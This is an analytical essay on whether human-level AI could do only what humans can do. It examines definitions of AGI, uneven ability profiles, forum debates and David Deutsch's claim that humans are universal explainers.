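# Whether human-level AI could do only what humans can do

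## The argument and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least human-level across nearly all cognitive tasks, from writing and programming to planning and scientific research. Many people expect its arrival to transform the economy and the balance of power between states. Some reply that it would change little. They reason that an AI with human-level ability could do only what humans can do, and that the world already has more than eight billion humans, so the first such AI would add almost nothing. We call this the equivalence argument.

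Human-level AI performs cognitive tasks about as well as a human does, but people agree on little else about the definition of AGI. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) describe a stage at which a system can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities on any task, and add that academics have not agreed on what would qualify. The equivalence argument concerns a machine that matches human abilities without exceeding them, so it does not cover superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Someone can hold that the first AGI would matter little and still think that a superintelligence would matter enormously.

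Today's AI systems are trained models. Training is a long computation that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model does its tasks well, and the finished model is a file containing those numbers. An operator loads the file onto chips to run it, and can run as many copies at once as the chips allow. The developer uses computing power once per model to train it (training compute), and the operator uses more for every hour that each copy runs (inference compute). A second copy of a model therefore needs only more inference compute, whereas people must each be trained, so a second surgeon needs about as many years of schooling as the first.

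### Two written versions

An early version of the argument appears in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011), a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the future of AI. lukeprog, who wanted to rebut the argument, collected objections to the idea that an AI could repeatedly improve its own design and so quickly surpass human ability. The first objection is that AGI "won't be a big deal" because "we already have 6 billion general intelligences on Earth". As an example, lukeprog cites the physicist David Deutsch, who wrote in the book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that he saw no reason to single AI out, since "we already have billions of humans". Deutsch knows about computers, and Barnum (2012), in a review also titled *The Beginning of Infinity*, credits him with the idea of a universal quantum computer.

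In a two-sentence reply, lukeprog does not dispute that humans and human-level AI would have equal abilities. He argues that digital minds can escape constraints that brains work under, and that their ability to run fast, copy themselves and coordinate on shared goals would be transformative by itself. Several readers complained that the list paired weak versions of the objections with ready-made answers. They had a point about this item, because one sentence from Deutsch does not show how he would conclude from the number of humans that AI is unimportant.

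The comments beneath the list are more useful, especially a long dispute between two members, Logos01 and faul_sname. Logos01 maintained that a human-equivalent AI is not especially likely to outdo a human at any given function, and called this "nearly tautological". Logos01 argued that running on a computer does not by itself give an artificial mind databases and calculators wired into its thoughts, as people assume, just as it does not make a word processor able to win at video games.

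According to faul_sname, the claim is "nowhere near tautological" unless human-level means roughly equal to a human in every domain. That definition covers humans themselves, perhaps whole brain emulations (software reproductions of a human brain), and a tiny fraction of other possible machines. People are terrible at some things, such as arithmetic, where even a simple pocket calculator beats them. If a machine used as much computation as a brain, faul_sname expected it would almost certainly beat people at the things they do worst, and thought a large lead in a few minor skills could change results drastically.

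Both of them were partly right, because they were using "human-equivalent" in two senses. If it means equal at every task, Logos01's claim is true by definition and gives no information about the machines that laboratories will produce. If it means roughly equal overall, the claim is a prediction that could be wrong. Logos01's wording is also too weak for the equivalence argument, since an AI that is "not especially likely" to beat humans at a function picked at random may still beat them at several.

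Logos01 often argues against the position that Logos01's own phrase "nearly tautological" seems to support. The dispute began when Logos01 rejected the line about six billion general intelligences, calling it a "problem of scale" because AGI would permit six trillion of them, or a thousand for every human, all working without pay. Logos01 therefore accepted something close to the argument's first premise but rejected its conclusion. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, made a similar move with more extravagant numbers, imagining trillions of machines with merely human IQ that run a million times faster.

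The user faul_sname objected that the six trillion would cost too much to run, since a trillion computers drawing 100 watts each would use upwards of 50 billion dollars of electricity an hour. (At ten cents a kilowatt-hour the figure is about 10 billion, which is still more than anyone could pay.) Logos01 replied that thinking is a tiny part of what a worker costs. Brains take perhaps a tenth of the food people eat, and food takes perhaps a tenth of an American's after-tax income, so about one percent of pay goes to running the brain. A machine with the same energy needs could also work around the clock, nearly four times the hours of an American employee, and Logos01 put the resulting advantage at 400 to 1. That calculation assumes a computer as energy-efficient as a brain. faul_sname answered that with 2011 hardware, matching even the lowest available estimate of the brain's processing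 power would take a machine that cost a little under 70 million dollars and was far less energy-efficient than a brain. Neither had a human-level AI to measure, so their figures can't establish what one would cost. But they were disagreeing partly about price, which the sentence about six billion intelligences does not mention.

Eight years later, George3d6 (2019), who believed the argument, stated it more fully in *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, posted to LessWrong in October 2019. The post begins by counting humans as 7,714,576,923 general intelligences already living on the planet. According to George3d6, most can be hired for under two dollars an hour, and keeping one running costs between 5 and 50 dollars a day. They can learn new skills, share what they know and produce modified versions of themselves. George3d6 observes that nobody complains of a severe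 shortage of humans, and that few people would name a higher birth rate as something that would greatly improve the future. On this view, ten times as many people would not make the world much better off, and hundreds of millions of people with good brains already cannot find work. George3d6 therefore advises anyone whose business requires a general intelligence to hire a human.

Most of George3d6's essay tries to answer the objection that quality counts, and that a few dozen copies of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would be worth more than millions of average minds. George3d6 argues that intelligence tests work as a filter: great achievers nearly always score well, but many of the very highest scorers achieve little, so a machine with an enormous score might be useless. Its builders also couldn't easily check whether it was useful. A program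 can learn to detect cancer from the records of past patients, because doctors eventually learn who had the disease, but it can't learn to cure cancer the same way, because nobody can go back and give a patient who died a different treatment. Present computers are far from able to simulate the body accurately enough, so the machine would need real-world trials, and somebody would have to provide money and equipment to an unproven machine. George3d6's last argument is that tools and resources limit progress more than minds do.

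This half of the essay concerns machines more intelligent than people, so it goes beyond the equivalence argument, and the headcount could still hold if it fails. In the discussion that followed, the essay's author, George3d6, described the headcount as a premise for a more modest inference, not a proof. The inference was that since extra human brains seem to add little, artificial ones modelled on them will probably add little too. Forum members voted the essay down to a score of minus eight, which at least one attributed to its insulting tone as well as its reasoning.

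George3d6's essay predicts "tremendous human progress" from machine learning over the following decades, provided that people treat it as a set of specialised tools. On this view, AI is valuable where it is unlike a person, and a program that mimics a human would be like a hammer that doubles as a teaspoon. The equivalence argument applies only so far as the first AGI resembles a person.

### The argument step by step

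Neither text sets the reasoning out in order. Put as strictly as possible, it has five steps:

1. A human-level AI has abilities equal to a human's.
2. A mind can discover only what other minds of equal ability could also discover.
3. So a human-level AI discovers nothing beyond human reach.
4. Humans are already plentiful.
5. So the first AGI matters little.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and steps 3 and 5 are conclusions drawn from them.

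Step 1 depends on what "human-level" means. It might describe a machine that exactly matches a person at each task, one that is at least as good as a person at each task, or one whose strengths and weaknesses average out to a human score. A machine of the third kind could be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, like the uneven profile faul_sname expected. The term also doesn't specify which human is the standard. Logos01 pointed out that "human-equivalent" includes both Sherlock Holmes and Karl Childers, the intellectually disabled man at the centre of the film *Sling Blade*.

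The word "could" in step 2 is ambiguous. One meaning is reach in principle, which is what a mind could achieve given unlimited time, memory and tools. Another is reach in practice, which is what a mind or a group achieves by a given date with given resources. Two minds with the same reach in principle may have very different reach in practice if one thinks faster. Whether a task is within "human" ability also depends on whether tools count. Designing a modern microprocessor, jacob_cannell wrote, is far beyond any number of people who have only their own brains, yet companies full of people with computers do it routinely.

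If both of those premises hold, and their words keep the same meaning throughout, step 3 follows. But "human reach" could mean the reach of one person or of the whole species over centuries. The first reading suits the argument, because a single AI equal to a single person would fall well short of what humanity has achieved collectively. Discoveries by AI systems are the natural evidence on step 3, but how they bear on it depends on what "could" means. If it means reach in practice, a result that people had sought for decades and an AI found first counts against step 3. If it means reach in principle, hardly any discovery could count, since a defender can always say that some human would eventually have made it.

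The headcount in step 4 is correct, and the dispute is over what it shows. An employer could hire most people at George3d6's two dollars an hour, but not a research chemist. Particular skills can remain scarce in a world with billions of people, and training more specialists takes decades. The premise also compares the existing population with one AI, or a few. Once a developer has a trained model, the number of minds it adds depends on how many copies the available inference compute can run. This is why Logos01 could accept equal abilities and still talk about trillions.

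Step 5 needs another premise, because a machine can be important without doing anything new in kind. A scribe could have written any page that a printing press produced, but the press mattered because it produced so many pages so cheaply. A defender has to add that human-level thinking is already so abundant that more of it, faster or cheaper, would be worth little. George3d6 tries to supply this premise with the remarks about unemployment and birth rates, but the one-line version in lukeprog's list omits it. Step 5 should also specify what or whom AI "matters" to, because an invention can make little difference to the world economy for years while giving its owner a large advantage over rivals.

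### Where the argument holds

The equivalence argument is right in one case. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine with exactly the abilities of an ordinary person at every task. It thinks at human speed, costs as much per hour as a person doing the same work, and only one copy of it ever runs. An employer who used it would get nothing that a human recruit would not have provided just as soon and as cheaply. The machine would add one general intelligence to a world where more than 300,000 babies are born every day. It would excite scientists and philosophers, but its work would make no visible difference.

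Every critic in the 2011 discussion drops at least one of those conditions. The reply in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* drops human speed and the single copy. Logos01 keeps the human abilities but drops the single copy and the human price, while faul_sname doubts that an AI's abilities would match a human's. George3d6 would allow more copies but deny that they made much difference. An AI could meet some of the four conditions and fail others, and the argument's conclusion is guaranteed only for one that meets them all.

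## "Human-level": an exact match, a minimum or an average

The equivalence argument assumes that a human-level AI has abilities equal to a human's. This is true only if "human-level" means an exact match on every task. An AI that is at least as good as a human on every task may be far better at some, and one that matches a human only on average may be better at some tasks and worse at others.

The argument concludes that the AI can do only what humans can do. Of the three readings, only an exact match guarantees this, because the AI and humans can then do the same tasks. A minimum requires the AI to do everything a human can, but allows it to do more. An orchestra, for example, can play anything written for a string quartet, but four string players can't perform a symphony. An average guarantees neither that the AI can do everything humans can nor that it can do only what they can, because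 the AI may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they can't do.

The argument would still work if "human-level" meant only a ceiling, so that the machine was no better than a human at anything but could be worse at many things. But AI developers don't put ceilings in their definitions, and a machine with one would be an odd thing to build. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that unveils its new AI and invites a customer to try it. The customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that its AI is human-level, and that most people can't do those things either.

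The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. She writes that present chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" in some respects to qualify, no matter how much their makers improved them in others (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*).

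### What current definitions require

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares how three large developers describe AGI. Microsoft says many people take it to be the point where an AI can match human performance at all tasks. OpenAI defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Microsoft's wording could just about mean an exact match. Google's sets a minimum over most tasks. OpenAI's rules out an exact match, since a machine that only equalled people at their work would not outperform them.

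Researchers at Google DeepMind have defined the minimum in more detail. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. To reach its "Competent" level, a system must perform at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and it may be superhuman on some of them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use "AGI" to mean a system at that level, which they describe as roughly as intelligent as a single human. They expect that "the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks", because current models are superhuman in many respects and lack only generality. This is a forecast and not part of the definition, so a machine at exactly the 50th percentile on every cognitive task would also qualify. A defender of the equivalence argument could say they mean that kind of machine, but they would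 then have to explain why anyone should expect the first AGI to be like that.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. Drawing on the tests that psychologists use on people, it divides cognition into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and the storage of long-term memories. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a total score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

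Each ability counts for at most 10%, so a system reaches 100% only by earning full marks in all ten. A full score therefore shows that the system meets a minimum in every ability, while a lower score shows only its average. The cap also hides any lead over humans, because a system that barely earns full marks in mathematics and one that surpasses every living mathematician both get 10%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, got full marks in mathematics, nothing for storing long-term memories, and 57% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

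### Which human

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. This is a fair criticism of the phrase when no comparison group is named. Researchers can still name a group and test its members, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with specifying theirs precisely. However, a machine that matched one group would be very different from a machine that matched another.

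One candidate is the median person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the AI. It sorts cognition into ten faculties. A system above the sample's median in all ten can match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in it. The median profile is a composite, since a real person is above the median in some faculties and below it in others.

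Morris and Sohl-Dickstein's percentiles, by contrast, count only adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. Applied consistently, the rule compares the machine with tax lawyers on tax law and with chemists on chemistry. A machine at the 50th percentile of every such group would be a middling tax lawyer, a middling chemist and a middling translator of Finnish, and nobody alive is all of those. Genewein and colleagues adopt this standard and call it "median human-level". Their version requires competence on most tasks, not all, but it still describes a range of skills that no person has.

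Some definitions use the best expert in each field as the standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one that requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also lists an older survey definition that requires only the performance of a typical human in most professions. Genewein and colleagues think that a system that performed at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no better than that in any of them, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. On that view, a machine could merely equal some human at each task and still be far more capable overall than any one human.

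The most demanding comparison is with all of humanity together. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their definition, and *From AGI to ASI* reserves something close to it for superintelligence. To qualify as superintelligent, a system would have to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The date is fixed because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without it, humans could count as able to do anything a superintelligence does, because they could build one and use it.

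A machine can outperform every individual and still fall short of humanity as a whole. Yampolskiy estimated in 2020 that a single agent with all the abilities of that year's specialised AI systems would on average outperform any one person across all possible problems, though perhaps not all of humanity together. Defenders of the equivalence argument can therefore claim more safely that the AI does nothing humans cannot if they use "human" to mean all of humanity. But their premise that the machine equals "a human" then compares it with humanity rather than with one person.

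### Abilities that cross human level at different times

Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that if an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, many of them, such as arithmetic, will be far past human level by the time it has the full set of human skills. An AI Impacts reference page on human-level AI (2014) also concluded that, in practice, the first human-level system is likely to be superhuman.

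The effect could be large. Suppose that human-level AI requires ten abilities, that a different one reaches human level each year, and that each doubles every year after that. When the tenth reaches human level, nine years after the first, the first has doubled nine times and stands at 2⁹ = 512 times human level, the second stands at 256 times, and so on. The AI first meets the minimum in that year, when it is already above human level at the other nine abilities.

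If the abilities also doubled yearly before crossing human level, the machine's average ability would reach that level much sooner, after about 2.3 years. Three of its abilities would then be above human level and seven below, with the weakest at about 1% of a human's. The machine would meet the minimum definition of "human-level" nearly seven years after it met the average one.

The figure of 512 comes entirely from the assumed growth:

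| Growth per year after crossing human level | First ability when the tenth crosses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 512 times human |
| 50% | 38 times human |
| 10% | 2.4 times human |
| None | Equal to human |

In the bottom row every ability stops improving at human level, so the result is an exact match. The first premise of the equivalence argument in effect assumes this row. Progress could slow near human level, for instance if a machine learned only by imitating people. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, also doubted that AI must pass quickly from ordinary ability to Einstein's, and concluded that a common argument for this, from brain size, does not work in a straightforward way. The leads would be smaller if growth were slow, or if the abilities reached human level at around the same time. The ratio has a clear meaning for sums per second, but hardly any for judgement or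 tact.

Real abilities have not risen in such an orderly way. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025, on a scale where 10 points for an ability meets the standard of a well-educated adult. Between the two models, mathematics rose from 4 to 10 and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7. The ability to retrieve stored knowledge without making things up stayed at 4, speed stayed at 3, and the storage of long-term memories stayed at 0.

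### What an average hides

An average and a minimum are two ends of one family of scores, as Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows. Take n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, and combine them as

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. As p falls, weak abilities pull the result down more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p goes towards minus infinity.

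Fourati applied the formula to the ten scores for GPT-5. The model got 58% on the ordinary average (a point above the original total), 16% on the geometric mean and zero at p = −1. A true geometric mean would also be zero, because one of the ten scores is zero, but Fourati replaces that score with a tiny constant. The choice of p therefore determines whether GPT-5 rates as more than halfway to AGI or barely started. GPT-5 is an old model now, but the same arithmetic applies to any system with one severe deficit.

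Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, so zero means average and 1 means one standard deviation above it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a school mathematics competition where human entrants averaged 6.24, a result of +1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or −1.02. The mean of the two results is +0.49, slightly above the human average, although the model was about two standard deviations above average on one task and one below on the other. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored +2.29 and +0.47 on the same tasks. It would therefore count as human-level on this pair if the human average is a minimum, but not if "human-level"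 means an exact match.

The mean also mixes two kinds of human, because the mathematics comparison is with strong students and the puzzle comparison is with a more ordinary group. The method allows researchers to cap scores at three standard deviations so that a few very large leads don't dominate the result. This can understate the abilities that count most against the equivalence argument. Morris, Altman and colleagues conclude that "human-level" does not have to mean "human-like". They concede that the unevenness might be temporary, if a sufficiently advanced AI could teach itself whatever it lacked. But that would improve the weak abilities and leave the strong ones unchanged.

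### The objection to any single scale

All of this assumes that it makes sense to speak of a level, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The possible goals and environments are very numerous, and any way of listing and weighing them is arbitrary. One researcher can build a model that gives every system a precise score for general intelligence, but another can always build an equally plausible model that ranks the systems differently. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few humans would make, sometimes within the same field.

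The technology writer Kevin Kelly had made a similar argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns better than any person could. Kelly considers human intelligence a very specific type that evolution shaped for survival on this planet. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities, and proposes judging machines by how quickly they learn important new tasks, whether or not humans can do them.

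Yampolskiy goes further and argues that humans are not general intelligences at all. He defines an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Some tasks are beyond any unaided human, such as telling from a photograph of a retina whether the person smokes, which specialised AI could already do in 2020. He also borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected its million fibres in a scrambled but fixed order, all the information would still reach the brain, but the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Yampolskiy infers that a true AGI would do things no human can, and that it would be the same thing as a superintelligence. The second inference follows from his definition, which is far more demanding than Google's or OpenAI's, and a defender of the equivalence argument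 can reply that the first AGI in the usual sense won't meet it. The retina example is harder to dismiss because AI can already do the task. The defender's best answer is that a doctor with the right software can also tell whether the person smokes.

If there is no single scale, the equivalence argument can't assume that an AI could be equal to a human overall. Reading "human-level" as an average requires a weight for each task, and there are no correct weights. The argument's critics also can't say that AI will reach the human point on the scale and keep climbing, or that a machine is hundreds of times as intelligent as a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that we can't dismiss a system's general ability because of one bizarre mistake, or infer broad ability from a high IQ score.

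It still makes sense to say that a machine is better than people at mathematics and worse at forming new memories, because comparing them task by task requires no weights. A clear lead on even one task rules out an exact match. The minimum can also still be used once somebody has chosen a list of tasks. People are likely to fill that list with things that people do well, so a machine may have further strengths that nobody thought to test.

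Kelly doubted that any machine would meet the minimum, because engineers have to make trade-offs. Different machines outdo the human body at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. This analogy has weakened now that a single model can write programs, translate and prove theorems, which once took separate systems. Even if it holds, it doesn't support the equivalence argument, because Kelly thought the main benefit of AI would be that it thinks differently from us.

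*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that intelligence is not a single quantity but argues that humans still far surpass chimpanzees. This argument works when one side is better at nearly everything that matters. It is a good reason to take superintelligence seriously, but it doesn't settle much about a first AGI that is better than humans at some things and worse at others.

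### Ordinary reasoning with the knowledge of every field

A machine could equal the specialists in each field, reason no better than they do, and still find things that none of them would. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's disease, cold or stress makes small blood vessels narrow and cuts off blood to the fingers and toes. Some medical papers reported that patients tended to have unusually viscous blood, with platelets that clumped easily. Other papers reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of researchers took almost no notice of each other's work. Swanson read both sets of papers and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

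A small controlled trial by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) gave the idea some support. Fish oil delayed the onset of attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

Swanson called such a connection "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning that every piece of it is in print but nobody has put the pieces together. The reasoning is easy. If fish oil reduces something that makes Raynaud's worse, it may relieve Raynaud's. The hard part is having read both sets of papers, and the number of pairs to check grows much faster than the number of specialities. A thousand specialities make 499,500 pairs, and a researcher who has mastered two specialities covers only one of those pairs. An AI with average reasoning and a working knowledge of all thousand could try every pair.

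Such a machine would need more than knowledge, because most pairs lead nowhere, a model that makes facts up would add false leads, and somebody still has to run the trial. A defender of the equivalence argument can also point out that Swanson was human. He found the link by searching for it deliberately, years after some of the evidence had appeared. The case shows that people can make such discoveries, but also that a machine "as good as a specialist in every field" would be more capable than any specialist.

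### Brain emulation as the nearest thing to an exact match

None of these points applies to a faithful whole brain emulation of one person. It would start with that person's memories, skills and blind spots, including poor arithmetic, and it would know one or two fields rather than a thousand. This is the hardest case for critics of the equivalence argument, because the first premise is true of it.

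Kelly doubted that anyone could build an emulation of a person at a sensible price. In theory, one computer can reproduce the computations of any other if it has unlimited time and memory, but real machines have limited amounts of both. Kelly concluded that only human-like tissue would produce very human-like thought in real time, and that growing such tissue would cost so much that it would be easier to make a human. This conclusion is too strong, since a slow emulation could have the same thoughts as its original, only later. But an emulation that was slower or more expensive than a person would not undermine the equivalence argument, because it would come close to the one case in which the argument plainly holds.

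A cheap emulation would be different, even if its abilities never exceeded its original's, because its owner could save and restore its state, and perhaps run it fast or in many copies. Logos01 pointed out that linking an artificial mind to databases and calculators would take engineering. If that worked for an emulation, the match would no longer be exact. It also matters whose brain is emulated, since an emulation of von Neumann would equal a human, but employers can't easily hire people that capable.

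Laboratories are not building AGI by copying brains, and the abilities of the models they train have been uneven from the start. For a brain emulation, or any other machine whose abilities stop at a person's, the equivalence argument depends entirely on its second premise, that minds of equal ability could make the same discoveries.

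## "Can": what is possible in principle and what gets done in time

According to the second premise of the equivalence argument, a mind can discover only what other minds of equal ability could also discover. "Can" may mean possible in principle, with unlimited time, memory and tools, or achievable in practice, in the time available. For example, a healthy adult can walk from Lisbon to Beijing, but not in a week. The premise has serious philosophical support in the first sense, most of it from David Deutsch, but it is false in the second, because two minds that can solve the same problems may work at very different speeds.

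### Humans as universal explainers

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, no mind could understand something that people could never understand. This claim covers superintelligence as well as human-level AI, so it is stronger than a defender of the equivalence argument needs.

The reasoning starts from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described imaginary machines that read and write symbols on an endless tape, each following a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine could imitate any other if given that machine's rules as instructions. Such a machine is called universal. Apart from their finite storage, a laptop and a patient person with a rulebook, a pencil and plenty of paper are both universal. A newer laptop is faster and stores more, but an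 older one could run all the same programs given enough time and storage.

Deutsch explained the remaining steps in *David Deutsch*, a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the brain is a universal computer, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the technology in it, to think just as fast.

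Deutsch then considered whether another mind might have a brain part that humans lack, such as one for mathematical insight or love. Any such part would be a computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that worked out which signals to send would do the same job, so a person born without the part could be given the device. He concluded that humans and AGIs have the same range of possible thoughts.

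Universal hardware is not enough for this conclusion. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it can't explain anything without a program for doing so. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, so on his view the important difference between apes and people is their software. He therefore also has to claim that people already have the program for creating explanations and that no program of a higher kind exists. In his book, he supports this with a conjecture that humans acquired the ability in a single jump, and offers a "guess" that every true AI would be a person in the same sense.

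If a higher kind of program did exist, Deutsch could say that people might install that too. But installing a superhuman mind in a person would not show that people can do what that mind does, just as installing a human mind in an ape would not show that apes can do physics.

### Rees and the chimpanzee

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies in the book that if human brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of automation could supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural.

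The second half of the dilemma is too quick. Rees says only that people might be unable to grasp the explanation for these parts of reality, not that there is none. Saying that a dog can't follow a proof isn't an appeal to magic. Deutsch gives a better reply in the interview, where he says that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why. Mathematicians met that standard when they proved that some statements are undecidable, but Rees has nothing comparable. Still, the lack of a known limit doesn't prove that there is none, and Deutsch told Patel that his own view is a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute.

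Rees answered Deutsch in *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, which Confluence republished from Aeon. He accepts that any process is computable in principle but argues that computing something is different from comprehending it. His example is the Mandelbrot set. The test for whether a number c belongs to the set starts from zero and repeatedly squares the result and adds c. With c = −1 the results go 0, −1, 0, −1 and never grow, so −1 is in the set. With c = 1 they go 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and grow without limit, so 1 is not. The complex numbers that belong to the set, plotted as points on a plane, form an endlessly intricate shape. A few lines of code can draw it, but nobody can picture it from the rule alone the way they can picture a circle.

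The science journalist John Horgan sided with Rees in the Scientific American article *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* He cites as evidence quantum mechanics, which he says physicists adopted because it works, not because it makes sense to them.

Rees and Horgan describe a failure of imagination, but people can discover things they cannot imagine. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, distinguish having an accurate theory of something from grasping it intuitively. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out its properties, including that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, though probably none of them can visualise it. Physicists likewise have an extremely accurate theory of the quantum world. Humans discovered the Mandelbrot set, so it is a poor example of something beyond human discovery.

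But intuition saves time. According to Boudry and colleagues, a beginner in quantum mechanics has to calculate even trivial results, while an expert often knows roughly what the answer should be and senses when a conclusion is wrong. A mind that could picture a tesseract as easily as people picture a cube might therefore do research in four-dimensional geometry much faster than human mathematicians, even if they could check every theorem on paper.

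Boudry and colleagues side with Deutsch on the larger question. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never understand curved space-time, because their brains had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. The aliens would have been wrong, because people later developed mathematics and instruments and pooled their knowledge. If science does have a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to feel like a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last, rather than a wall.

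That supports the premise well as a claim about what is possible in principle. But the aliens would have been right if they had said only that no human would understand curved space-time for the next 39,000 years. And if the limit is a swamp, how far anyone gets depends on how much effort they can put in, so fast or numerous minds would have an advantage.

### Patel's challenge

Patel asked Deutsch whether even all humans have the same range. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do things like add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that brain damage can impose hardware limits, but that a problem affecting a quarter of the population must be one of software, meaning what people have learned and what they care about. He said a friend of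 his would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to learn it. But when some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

Patel objected that people were unlikely to choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs. He added that identical twins raised in different families have similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replied that no study can control for everything, and that parents may respond to traits in their children that nobody has identified. Patel's argument is stronger here, because an unidentified trait could explain almost any result.

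The practical difference remains, whatever its cause. Deutsch said that people who can't read a driving licence would have to learn a large part of a different culture before they could understand quantum computers. That would take years, and they might never want to do it. An employer who needs a quantum physicist this year therefore can't hire one of them, even though everyone could become one in principle.

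Deutsch told Patel that unlimited horizons do "not guarantee that we will get anywhere". He thinks people could have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s, and he blamed the delay on the culture of theoretical physics since the 1920s. In another interview, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan mentioned the physicist Edward Witten's opinion that consciousness will always be a mystery. Deutsch answered that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". He didn't say when people would understand consciousness, and his theory doesn't predict when.

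### A trillion steps by hand

Deutsch himself raised the most important qualification, telling Patel that some tasks depend on the speed of computation and that people could not solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem in the age of the universe. The problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns home. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible round trips, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Twenty cities give about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need almost two years. For thirty cities it would need about 10,000 times the present age of the universe.

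A better method helps far more than a faster computer here. A computer a thousand times faster could check every route for only 22 cities in a similar time. But a method known since 1962 reuses the answers to smaller versions of the problem and takes at most about n² × 2ⁿ steps. For thirty cities that is just under a trillion steps, which the original computer could finish in about a quarter of an hour.

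A person could follow the same method with pencil and paper, because each step is simple arithmetic. The times for a round trillion steps are as follows:

| Who does the work | Time for a trillion steps |
|---|---|
| One person, one step a second, never stopping | 32,000 years |
| One person, one step a second, eight hours a day | 95,000 years |
| A million people, never stopping, with the work perfectly divided | 12 days |
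| A computer doing a billion steps a second | 17 minutes |

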